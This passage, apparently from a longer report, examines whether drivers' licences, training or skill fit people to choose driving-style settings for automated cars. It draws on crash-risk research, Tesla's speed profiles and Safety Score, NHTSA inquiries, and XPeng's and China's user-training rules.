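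Drivers learn more from experience about what can go wrong than about how often it does. Suppose a woman passes one cyclist a day for 50 years, about 18,000 in all. At the invented collision rates for passing a cyclist, she should expect 0.07 collisions if she always leaves 1.0 metre and 0.04 if she always leaves 1.5. She will probably never hit anyone at either distance, and may sincerely report that 1.0 metre is safe. Only somebody with the records of a whole fleet could see that the shorter distance doubles the number of injured cyclists.

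Speed is just as hard to judge from the driving seat. *Driver behavior* (Evans, 2004) describes research on Swedish roads before and after speed limits changed. Crashes rose with the square of the average speed, serious-injury crashes with its cube, and fatal crashes with its fourth power. If every car on a road went at 84 km/h instead of 80, a difference few drivers would notice, this formula would predict 10 per cent more crashes, 16 per cent more with serious injuries and 22 per cent more fatal ones.

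In Adelaide, researchers compared the speeds of cars that had been in injury crashes on 60 km/h roads with those of other cars at the same places and times of day. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. That is a much steeper increase than the Swedish formula gives, perhaps because people who speed also take other risks, as Evans suggests. Speed might affect risk differently again in a driverless fleet. But a traffic researcher who has never driven could still predict the effect of a speed setting better than most motorists.

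### What a driving licence tests

Britain's driving test is a convenient example because it examines knowledge, hazard perception and control separately.

| Part of the test | What the candidate has to do | What nobody asks her |
|---|---|---|
| 50 multiple-choice questions | Know the rules and signs | Whether the rules share out risk fairly |
| 14 video clips | Click as soon as a hazard starts to develop | How far to slow down for a hazard that will probably come to nothing |
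| About 40 minutes on the road | Control the car, obey the signs and keep up with traffic | How much delay is worth how much risk to someone else |

Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph. A learner who remembers the number gets the mark without having to explain why it isn't 1.2 or 2.0, or say who should give way if the road is too narrow for 1.5. Officials made that trade-off, and most motorists can follow it for life without thinking about what they would have chosen. During the road test, the examiner decides how much hesitation is too much and can mark her down for it, so a learner who refused to pass anybody would fail.

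Pennsylvania's driving test is narrower, covering only "a limited set of procedural driving skills", according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash risk* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025). Britain added the video clips to its test in 2002, so a driver who passed in the 1990s has never taken that part.

### Racing drivers on the public road

A licence could still be useful evidence if people who learn to drive well also come to prefer safer driving. Evans distinguishes driver performance, what a driver can do, from driver behaviour, what the driver actually does. Motorists normally choose their own speed and gaps, and can use extra skill to go faster or overtake in tighter spaces. In a driverless car, the software supplies the performance but whoever chooses the settings decides the behaviour, so it matters whether skilled drivers choose well.

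In the early 1970s, the US road safety agency considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given drivers of proven high skill privileges that ordinary drivers lacked. Motoring enthusiasts assumed that such drivers were safer. An editor at *Road and Track* had long claimed that licensed racers were more skilled, more aware of hazards and more interested in driving well than "ordinary chaps".

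In *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, Williams and O'Neill (1974) compared the public-road records of drivers in Florida, New York and Texas who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. In all three states, the racers had more crashes per driver, more speeding offences, more other moving offences and more non-moving offences, such as those for parking or paperwork. Williams and O'Neill thought this cast considerable doubt on the Master Driver's License.

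According to Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991), an earlier version of Evans's chapter, the racers reported driving further than the others, which explains some but not all of the difference. Nobody can tell from the records whether racing made these people bolder or bold people took up racing. They might have crashed even more without their training, though Evans thinks this unlikely. The cause hardly matters for granting privileges, because a licensing office that selected people by racing skill would get the extra crashes either way.

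Newer evidence is more favourable to racers. In 2017 researchers at the Queensland University of Technology surveyed 5,413 Australian drivers online for AIMSS, a motor-sport safety institute, which published the results as *Association Between Advanced Driver Training, Involvement in Four-Wheeled Motor Sport, and Crashes* (2018). They compared motor-sport participants and graduates of advanced driving courses with members of a motoring club and a commercial survey panel. Among people who drove at least 20,000 km a year, 18 to 19 per cent of each group had crashed in the previous five years. Racers did worse in only one comparison, against the survey panel among people who drove 10,000 to 20,000 km a year.

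These people reported their own crashes, and the researchers did not ask who was at fault. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that racers or course graduates are safer than anyone else. The racers were also somewhat more accepting of speeding, scoring 3.3 on a questionnaire where the other groups scored 2.6 to 2.8. That finding may matter more than the crash figures, because someone who crashes after losing patience behind a tractor might still choose a sensible setting at home, but a relaxed attitude to speed would affect the setting itself.

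Racing also rewards drivers for using all the grip their tyres can give, which is the wrong habit for public roads, where a good driver stays well short of that limit.

### Courses, hazard tests and practice

If training made drivers take fewer risks, drivers who took courses should crash less. Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* combines 24 randomised trials, 23 of them American, of courses for people who already had licences. In the 15 trials that counted crashes, drivers who took a course had 98 crashes for every 100 among drivers who did not, and the true figure probably lies between 96 and 101. Drivers who took a course also had about 4 per cent fewer traffic offences, but this may only reflect bias in the trials.

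Nearly 300,000 people took part in the trials behind some of these estimates, so a large benefit is very unlikely. However, 20 of the trials tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records. The reviewers rated the trials' quality as poor and last searched for studies in October 2005. Later summaries have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of reviews, found no reduction in crashes from driver education in any of the four reviews it covered.

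School driving courses may even do harm. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, raised the concern that these courses lead teenagers to get licences earlier, which puts more inexperienced drivers on the road.

The findings for beginners are more mixed. In the one trial that randomly assigned American learners to lessons behind the wheel, conducted in DeKalb County, Georgia, and reported in 1983, the lessons did not reduce crashes overall. Walshe and colleagues cite a re-analysis that found 13.1 per cent fewer crashes in the first six months. The traffic researcher Raymond Peck, whose review appears in *Learning to Drive Safely*, thought ordinary driver education might cut crashes by 0 to 5 per cent over the first 6 to 12 months.

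Testing hazard perception has a better record than testing car control. After Britain introduced video clips to test hazard perception, Wells and colleagues (2008) surveyed new drivers who had passed before and after the change. In their first year, those who had taken the clips reported about 11 per cent fewer crashes that happened on public roads, above low speed, and for which they accepted some blame. The drivers were not assigned at random, and other things may have changed between the two groups. But choosing a driverless car's settings is more like spotting hazards early than like parking neatly.

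Graduated licensing also works, but its success has less to do with competence. New drivers spend a minimum time as learners and then face limits, often on night driving or carrying teenage friends. Russell and colleagues (2011) reviewed 34 evaluations and found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15 per cent in the first year. Part of this reduction comes from keeping beginners off the road when driving is most dangerous, which can prevent crashes even if they are no better at judging risk.

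Experience itself seems to help. Walshe and colleagues note that crash risk peaks in the first two or three months after a driver gets a licence and falls to adult levels within about two years. But skill doesn't account for all of the later improvement. In American figures from Science Serving Society, drivers aged 40 had about one sixth as many severe crashes per mile as drivers aged 20, even though younger people see better and react faster. Evans thinks most of the difference comes from the risks people choose to take.

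None of these researchers measured whether better drivers make better choices for a driverless car. Crash records also reflect tiredness, alcohol and distraction, which don't affect a setting once someone has chosen it. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that skilled drivers will choose safe settings.

### Bus drivers, taxi drivers and their opinions

Among some professional drivers, greater skill is associated with fewer crashes. A study that followed Helsinki bus and tram drivers from 1947 to 1973 found that those who did better on a series of performance tests had fewer crashes. Researchers in Calgary found a similar link between bus drivers' crashes and how well they processed information. A British study of bus drivers found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

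Evans's explanation is that a bus company sets the route and schedule, so skilful drivers can't use their skill to go faster. The results therefore show that skill improves safety once somebody else has chosen how to drive. In a driverless fleet, the software similarly takes the place of the bus driver, and whoever picks the settings takes the place of the company. A driving test would therefore test that person on the software's job rather than their own.

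In a 1949 study of Canadian taxi drivers, Tillmann and Hobbs linked crash records to character rather than skill. They compared 96 drivers who had each had at least four crashes with 100 who had no crash record, matched for age, sex and experience. They concluded that "a man drives as he lives", and that people who are cautious, tolerant and considerate in private life tend to drive that way too. An interviewer gathered much of the evidence while riding in the taxis and could often have guessed which group a driver belonged to, so the finding is suggestive at best.

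Professional drivers may still be worth consulting. A taxi driver knows where passengers fling doors open and which crossings schoolchildren ignore. Veljko Dubljević's group, which surveyed the philosophers, has also interviewed professional drivers about the moral and social effects of driverless cars. Interviews can reveal dangers that an engineer has never met, but they don't test whether the drivers predict risks correctly. Taxi drivers also have a conflict of interest, since a robotaxi too cautious to overtake cyclists would not threaten their jobs. A company could reasonably ask professional drivers to review near misses and criticise a proposed setting without letting them choose it.

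### How drivers want to be driven

A person's own driving may be a poor guide to how she wants a car to drive her. Peng, Merat and colleagues, in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, put 24 licensed drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each sat through automated drives along the same five miles of simulated Bedfordshire road. One drive replayed a recording of a "defensive" human driver, and another a faster, "aggressive" one. A machine-learning program trained on ten people's driving produced a third, which participants generally liked least.

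At 24 points along the road, the participants rated either how comfortable the ride was or how close it was to their own driving, which the researchers called naturalness. They also filled in a questionnaire on sensation seeking, the appetite for new and intense experiences. The table gives the odds of a high rating for the defensive style divided by the odds for the aggressive style, so 1 means no difference.

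| Participants | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 13 lower sensation seekers | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 11 higher sensation seekers | 4.5 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The higher sensation seekers found the aggressive style about as close to their own driving as the defensive style, but they were much more comfortable with the defensive style. Even bold drivers seem to want a calmer ride from another driver or a computer than they would give themselves.

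In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, reported in *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*, Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues told 35 people to drive as if they were in a hurry. Those who scored higher for sensation seeking drove faster, with a correlation of 0.63. The link was very strong among the 20 drivers aged up to 40 and absent among the older ones. If a carmaker copied its customers' driving, a young thrill seeker's car would therefore probably go faster than he would like as a passenger, and people outside it would bear some of the extra risk.

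Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust Towards Automated Vehicles*, found much the same preference in an online survey of 204 licensed drivers in China. Participants watched videos of a careful and an aggressive automated car. The careful one stayed 1.7 seconds behind other cars instead of 0.9, and stopped 10 metres from pedestrians on a crossing instead of 5. The researchers classed 133 participants as aggressive drivers and 71 as careful ones, based on their answers about breaking traffic rules. Both groups trusted the careful car more. Among participants who began with high trust in the technology, careful drivers trusted the aggressive car about 2 points less than the careful one on a 7-point scale, and aggressive drivers trusted it about 1.3 points less.

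These results suggest that passengers might choose safer driving-style settings than their own driving habits would suggest. But everyone in the three studies had a licence, so the results can't show that learning to drive produced the preference. Comfort also doesn't always protect people outside the car. A car that avoids the hard braking and high speed that passengers feel will often be safer for everybody, but passengers don't feel the difference between passing a cyclist at 1.0 metre and at 1.5. The Leeds participants had little chance to react to such differences, because all three styles kept to much the same position in the lane.

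### People who cannot drive

People who cannot drive stand to gain the most from driverless cars, including blind people, many people with epilepsy, and older people who have given up their licences. A rule that only licensed drivers may choose settings would exclude them. For example, a blind woman who rode in her own driverless car every day would not be allowed to make it corner more gently. Her sighted neighbour, who would not drive his car either, could change the same setting because he passed a driving test 30 years ago.

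She also uses the road as a pedestrian. Someone who crosses streets by ear knows, as few motorists do, how it feels when a quiet car turns across her path. Requiring a driving licence to vote on a mandatory setting would exclude people whose safety depends heavily on how much room and time the cars give them.

In May 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled readers of a robotics website on their views of unlicensed passengers and published the answers in Robohub's *Kids with wheels* (2014).

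| Should this person be allowed to ride alone in a driverless car? | Yes | Yes, with conditions | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under the driving age | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| Older person who no longer has a licence | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Legally blind person | 58% | 5% | 37% |

The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who read about robots for pleasure are not a representative sample of the public. They answered in 2014, before anyone could order a driverless taxi. The pollsters suspected that many respondents imagined the passenger having to take over in an emergency, which nobody in a driverless car has to do. The poll was about riding alone and did not cover the right to choose the car's settings.

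One of the pollsters' remarks has held up better. They wrote that if cars often broke down in the middle of the road, the licence exam might have included some basic mechanics. A test should cover what the person will have to do. Someone choosing a car's settings has to foresee their effects on other people, which does not require good eyesight or quick reactions. Licensing authorities take away licences for failing sight, seizures and dementia, but of these only dementia is likely to stop a person from judging a trade-off.

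An examiner could therefore test knowledge of traffic risk without making anyone drive. The examiner might ask how much further a car travels at 50 km/h in two seconds than in one, or whether deaths would rise by less than 5 per cent, about 5 per cent or much more if a fleet drove 5 per cent faster. Other questions could ask what might happen next near an ice-cream van parked on a residential street, or who takes on more risk when a car moves half a metre away from a cyclist. A blind candidate could answer all of these if someone read them aloud. Licensed drivers should have to answer them too, because their driving tests never covered most of them.

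Such a test would make sense only for settings that move risk onto other people. Nobody should need to pass an exam to make her own car pull away from traffic lights more smoothly.

A motorist might object that knowing the answers is different from having had to brake on ice. The objection has some merit, and riding as a passenger or cycling in traffic gives people only part of the experience of driving. A current trial in Pennsylvania may help show how much of a driver's sense of danger people can learn on a screen. Walshe and colleagues are randomly assigning about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 to six hours of professional lessons in a car, two hours of online training in spotting hazards, or an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. A phone app will count how often they brake hard in their first months with a licence.

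The researchers expect the online hazard training to improve safety more than the lessons do, and the lessons to do more for the pass rate in the state examination. If they are right, the examination rewards the less protective kind of training. They expect to finish collecting their main results in December 2027. But all of their learners will also practise on real roads, so the trial can't show that somebody who never drives would learn as much from the online training. A regulator could test this more directly by asking drivers and non-drivers to predict how a change of setting would affect each group of road users, then simulating the change.

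## Tesla's speed profiles and Safety Score

Tesla already lets customers choose how fast and how assertively their cars drive, and for just over a year it required them to earn a good score for their own driving first. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route through city streets. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, which Tesla classes as level 2, according to a regulator's summary on the Center for Auto Safety's website. The chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's owner's manual includes the warning "You are driving Model S at all times." The person who picks the setting is therefore also the responsible driver, unlike a passenger with an ethical knob.

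### From Sloth to Mad Max

The driver picks one of five speed profiles on the touchscreen or by rolling a button on the steering wheel, even while the car is moving. The car uses the same profile on the next trip unless the driver changes it. The manual describes them like this:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
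| Standard | At normal speed, adjusting to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Sloth chooses lanes more conservatively than Chill, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. The notes also warn that the car's speed may differ from the speed limit and that the driver is responsible for the car's speed. By August 2026, Tesla had changed the description of Sloth to "at or below the speed limit".

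Tesla's speed profiles set the car's driving style, which affects everyone near it. But drivers can't learn from the manual how fast Hurry or Mad Max will go. After driving one version of the software, a Teslarati tester thought that Hurry went no faster than about 10 mph over the limit on highways.

Drivers used to have more exact control over speed. In April 2025, Tesla offered three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, and a separate setting for the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit. Tesla removed that setting with version 14 in October 2025. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed in August 2026 that he had no plans to bring back a user-set top speed, which he called an "anti-pattern", according to ITHome's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*. Many owners objected. They wanted the profile to control driving style and the driver to control speed, especially since the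 driver pays any speeding fine.

ITHome also reports that the profiles behave differently after each update, sometimes very differently. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others saw Mad Max drive below the speed limit. An owner who tried all five profiles in the spring and chose Standard might find that it drives differently by summer. Even if she had passed a test on the profiles, her knowledge would soon be out of date.

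### Four minutes saved, 56 metres added

A driver who lets his car do 85 mph instead of 65 for 20 miles arrives about four minutes earlier. Tesla doesn't publish the speeds its Mad Max profile uses, but drivers can switch the system on at any speed below 85 mph.

Now suppose he comes round a bend to find a queue of stopped cars. The distance he needs is the distance he covers before the brakes come on, plus the braking distance:

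stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The figures below assume that the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is reasonable for good tyres on a dry road. The delay before braking is half a second if the software detects the queue and 1.5 seconds if the driver has to.

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance from 65 mph | Stopping distance from 85 mph | Speed of the faster car where the slower one stops |
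|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 75 m | 122 m | 58 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 104 m | 160 m | 63 mph |

If the driver has to notice the queue himself, driving at 85 mph instead of 65 adds 56 metres to his stopping distance. At the point where he would just have stopped from 65 mph, he is still doing 63 mph. Most people would probably guess a much lower speed, because he started only 20 mph faster. The faster car travels further before it starts to brake, and then has 71 per cent more energy to lose.

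The four minutes benefit the driver and any passengers who are also in a hurry. Unlike the egoistic mode on an ethical knob, Mad Max puts the driver at greater risk, as well as other people, to save the driver time. The equivalent in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would be to give lost time more weight relative to risk. People at the back of the queue share the danger without saving any time, and so do drivers in the next lane when the car changes lanes more often.

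Sloth also delays the drivers behind and may tempt them to overtake. But a delay of a few minutes is much easier to justify to someone than a crash at 63 mph, so Sloth seems a sensible default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that Sloth also calms new users, who can be alarmed when the car exceeds the limit soon after they switch on FSD.

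### Rolling stops and the return of Mad Max

Tesla introduced an earlier set of profiles in October 2021. Drivers could choose Chill, Average or Assertive, which changed the car's following distance and acceleration, according to the website Not a Tesla App. Average and Assertive also allowed rolling stops. The car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 mph if every road into it had a stop sign and a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

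Many human drivers do the same, but the law requires a full stop. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

This recall limited what a customer could choose, even though the customer was responsible for the driving. A motorist who rolls through a stop sign breaks the law at one junction and risks a fine, but a manufacturer that offers rolling stops as an option has planned for thousands of people to do the same. NHTSA treated that as a safety problem in the product.

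NHTSA's first response to Mad Max put more emphasis on the driver. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* recounts that Tesla used the name in 2018, before Full Self-Driving was available, and revived it in October 2025. Reports soon followed of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) describes how Tesla reposted a customer's praise that ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying the law.

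Making the driver responsible settles who should pay a speeding fine, but not whether Tesla should offer a profile that lets the car exceed the limit. The rolling-stop recall suggests that driver responsibility isn't always enough.

Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry into whether cars using the system break traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving against traffic. The inquiry covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. According to Shepardson, in six of the reports a car ran a red light and then crashed. NHTSA had gathered all 58 reports before Mad Max returned, so they are evidence about the system in general, but not about whether Mad Max is more dangerous than the other profiles.

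The inquiry has moved slowly. NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer, but asked for more time because its staff had to review thousands of records by hand. NHTSA moved the deadline for key answers to 23 February, CBT News reported, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted a further partial extension in March. A separate inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust has reached the more serious stage of an engineering analysis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

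To find out whether faster profiles cause more crashes, a researcher would need crash counts and mileage for each profile on similar roads. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cars had travelled using the system, but manufacturers don't have to report this routinely. Two senators criticised this gap in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). They also accused Tesla of making its safety record look better than it is. Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its cars with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder ones. It also counted a crash against the system only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who chose Mad Max because he had heard that the system was ten times safer than a human would have been relying on these comparisons.

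### Changes up to December 2026

Tesla began sending version 15 to early-access users in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If he cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing down there. A driver who wants to speed past a camera outside a school every morning would have to cancel only twice, and he could delete the saved location later.

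The new version also monitors drivers less strictly in the faster profiles. In June, Teslarati tested Hurry and Mad Max and concluded that Tesla was monitoring drivers more closely in those profiles. The earlier arrangement makes more sense because a car at 85 mph travels 38 metres for every second its driver looks at a phone, compared with 29 metres at 65 mph.

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations, so it might reply that the software now needs less supervision. But Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla has not published the baseline for this figure. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected a wider release of the software in December, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*.

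Speed settings vary by country. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles there, from Sloth to Hurry, and no Mad Max. European drivers still had a percentage setting that let them exceed the limit by up to half, so they could set a car to 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* reports that the Dutch regulator confirmed in November 2026 that it had approved an update cutting the maximum from 50 per cent to 10. The setting also returns to zero at the start of every trip, so drivers who want to speed must choose it again each time, whereas an American car keeps its last profile.

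This is close to the legal cap on selfish settings that Contissa and colleagues proposed for the ethical knob. European governments disagree about how large the allowance should be. Germany made the 10 per cent cap a condition of supporting EU-wide approval, while Sweden wants no allowance. A Belgian pedestrian safety group found that the system had exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested, though evidently before the cut. The European vote had been delayed until December at the earliest.

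Tesla also runs driverless taxis, but it does not appear to let their passengers choose a profile. The manual covers only cars with a supervising driver, and Tesla has announced no equivalent control for taxi passengers. The company would then be responsible for both choosing the profile and driving the car. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is considering a petition over allegations that the taxis speed through active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 cars. The evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, none involving a crash, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

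### A driving test that lasted a week

In September 2021, Tesla started using a Safety Score to decide who could join the public test of Full Self-Driving. About 2,000 drivers had taken part until then, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Anyone else who had paid for the software could apply by pressing a button in the car, and Tesla reviewed their scores over seven days (Tesla North, *How Tesla's Safety Score (Beta) is Calculated*, 2021).

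The car recorded five factors. The last column of the table shows what a driver would score, under the formula in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, by doing as badly as possible on one factor and perfectly on the other four.

| Factor | What the car measures | Highest value the formula counts | Score at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings (*w*) | Warnings of a likely collision ahead, per 1,000 miles | 101.9 | 49 |
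| Hard braking (*b*) | Time slowing by more than 0.3 g, as a percentage of time slowing by more than 0.1 g | 7.4 | 78 |
| Aggressive turning (*t*) | Time turning at more than 0.4 g, as a percentage of time turning at more than 0.2 g | 17.1 | 94 |
| Unsafe following (*f*) | Time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 60 | 99 |
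| Forced disengagement (*d*) | 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, shuts off after the driver ignores three warnings, otherwise 0 | 1 | 95 |

(One *g* is the acceleration of a falling object, so braking at 0.3 g takes 6.7 mph off the car's speed each second.)

The formula first predicts the number of collisions per million miles:

predicted collisions = 0.682854 × 1.014495^*w* × 1.127294^*b* × 1.019630^*t* × 1.001444^*f* × 1.317958^*d*

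It then converts the prediction into a score:

Safety Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × predicted collisions

An invented driver, Maria, gets 10 collision warnings per 1,000 miles, with 2 per cent hard braking, 3 per cent aggressive turning and 20 per cent unsafe following, and never loses Autopilot for inattention. Her multipliers are, in that order, 1.155, 1.271, 1.060, 1.029 and 1. Multiplying them together and by 0.682854 gives 1.09 predicted collisions per million miles, and a score of 91. If she had also ignored three warnings on Autopilot, the prediction would rise to 1.44 and her score would fall to 83.

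At first Tesla admitted only drivers who scored 100. It lowered the pass mark in steps, to 80 by September 2022. The formula predicts 1.57 collisions per million miles for a driver who scores 80, 2.3 times the rate for one who scores 100. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* says most drivers should score 80 or above, so by then the test would have kept out only a minority.

Tesla dropped the Safety Score requirement in November 2022, when Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought the software could request it. He had promised a general release that year, and Tesla seems to have made the change because of that plan rather than any finding about the score.

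### What the score could show

In one way, the Safety Score was a better test than a driving exam. An examiner watches a candidate on their best behaviour for 40 minutes, while Tesla recorded ordinary trips for a week. The score measured how people chose to drive, which Evans found to matter more than how well they could drive.

Tesla fitted the formula to 6 billion miles of driving by its customers, so the five factors probably have some connection with crashes. But it did not publish how well an individual's score predicted that person's later crashes, and the formula has changed a great deal since. In 2021, collision warnings could lower a score more than any other factor. Version 2.2, which Tesla describes as more accurate, leaves them out. Drivers who failed under the first formula because of too many warnings might have passed under the later one.

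The low weight on following distance looks especially odd. A driver who spent 60 per cent of the counted time less than a second behind other cars could still score 99. He would probably also set off collision warnings and brake hard, which would lose him more points. But if he avoided both, Tesla would have treated him as one of its safest drivers. The first version of the score did not count speeding.

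Candidates also knew that the car was monitoring their driving. In CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), the writer describes trying never to touch the brake, which made him follow less closely and look further ahead. He thought some of these habits might last, but he found some of the caution extreme and looked forward to braking normally again. Teslarati reported that other drivers lost points for driving that seemed cautious.

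The rule on hard braking could reward bad decisions. A driver's score fell if she braked hard to stop for a yellow light, but not if she drove through it. She would also have lost points for braking hard for a child in the road. Tesla later stopped counting braking for yellow lights when the car could detect them.

An easier way to raise a score was to use Autopilot, because the first version ignored mistakes that happened while Autopilot was on but counted the miles. Suppose a driver scored 80 on a day when he drove 50 miles himself. The next day he drove five careful miles, scored 100, and let Autopilot drive another 195. His average weighted by all the miles was 96, but it would have been 82 if only the miles he drove himself had counted. Tesmanian reports that Tesla closed this loophole in version 1.2 and also stopped Autopilot miles from lowering the rate of collision warnings.

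Even an accurate Safety Score would have mostly tested how well someone drives. Supervising the system requires paying attention while a computer drives and noticing when it is about to make a mistake. Forced Autopilot disengagement was the only factor that measured anything like that, and a driver could avoid it entirely by not using Autopilot.

The Safety Score didn't measure how well a driver would choose a speed profile. Within weeks of introducing the score, Tesla let drivers who had qualified by driving gently choose between Chill, Average and Assertive profiles. In two of these, the car rolled through stop signs. Nobody had asked the drivers what the profiles changed or how a faster one would affect other people. The car didn't record how much room they gave cyclists or how fast they passed a school. A driver might score 100 because she cared about everyone on the road, or because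 she drove slowly for a week to get the software.

Tesla's insurance business uses the company's Safety Score to set premiums in several states. Contissa and colleagues expected insurers to charge more for selfish settings, but choosing one doesn't raise a premium based on this score. Version 2.2 penalises a driver for going 20 per cent faster than the car ahead, unless Full Self-Driving is on, and Tesla's *Safety Score* shows that the current formula still excludes driving with the system on. A customer who speeds past other traffic himself may therefore pay a higher premium, while his score stays the same if he selects Mad Max and the car does the speeding.

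## Lessons and tests before a driver may switch automation on

Tesla judged applicants for its software by a week of their driving, without asking them anything about the software. The Chinese carmaker XPeng tests customers' knowledge of its system before they can switch it on. From 1 January 2027, a Chinese national standard will require user training for driver assistance. These lessons and tests are for drivers who must keep watching the road, but a regulator who wanted to test users of driverless cars would probably start by copying them.

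### XPeng's nine questions

XPeng's Navigation Guided Pilot (NGP) changes lanes and takes motorway entrances and exits while the driver supervises. According to 42HOW's *xpeng ngp victory of user education and user experience* (2021), ordinary customers might dangerously mistake this for automatic driving that frees their hands and feet. When a test driver switched NGP on, a QR code appeared on the car's central screen. The driver had to scan it, watch a safety video that he could not skip or fast-forward, and answer nine questions to show that he had understood. XPeng also prepared a presentation stressing that NGP only assists the driver.

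42HOW reported that XPeng would later give the test to ordinary users. XPeng executive Brian Gu has since confirmed in Auto Express' *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars* that customers must "complete a tutorial session and be able to pass the test" to unlock automated driving features.

A crash in October 2025 shows why a carmaker might want drivers to take lessons and pass a test first. A Changan car using driver assistance on an expressway in Jiangxi Province failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane, and a family of three died. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 360 metres. Official investigators mainly blamed his distraction and over-reliance on the system, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

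XPeng's lesson would have taught this driver that he had to keep watching. But he may have known that already, just as most people who text while driving know they shouldn't. A quiz can correct a false belief about what the car can do, but it can't make a bored driver pay attention.

### What China will require

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the new standard, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026. Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* that 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had the kind of system the standard covers.

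Drivers will have to read the instructions and complete training before they use a combined driver assistance system, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026). While it is on, they must hold the wheel and watch the road. They must also confirm from time to time that they have read and understood the instructions. The rules on informing users are more detailed than those in the equivalent United Nations regulation, according to 经济参考报's *组合驾驶辅助系统安全强制国标发布* (2026).

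A separate official guide, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, forbids manufacturers from exaggerating what a system can do or giving it a name that suggests the car drives itself. This should make training easier, because drivers will have fewer false claims to unlearn.

In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) consulted on a draft safety standard for combined driver-assistance systems, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求*. Under the draft, the system may not activate until it has established that the driver has completed the training and has confirmed that they have read and understood the instructions. If the final standard keeps this rule, someone who borrows a car will need their own training, even if the owner has already completed it.

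The draft also limits drivers' choices. They could not set the car to exceed the speed limit by a standard margin, as Tesla drivers in Europe can. If the car went over the limit, for example because the driver pressed the accelerator, it would have to sound an alert and show a continuous visual warning.

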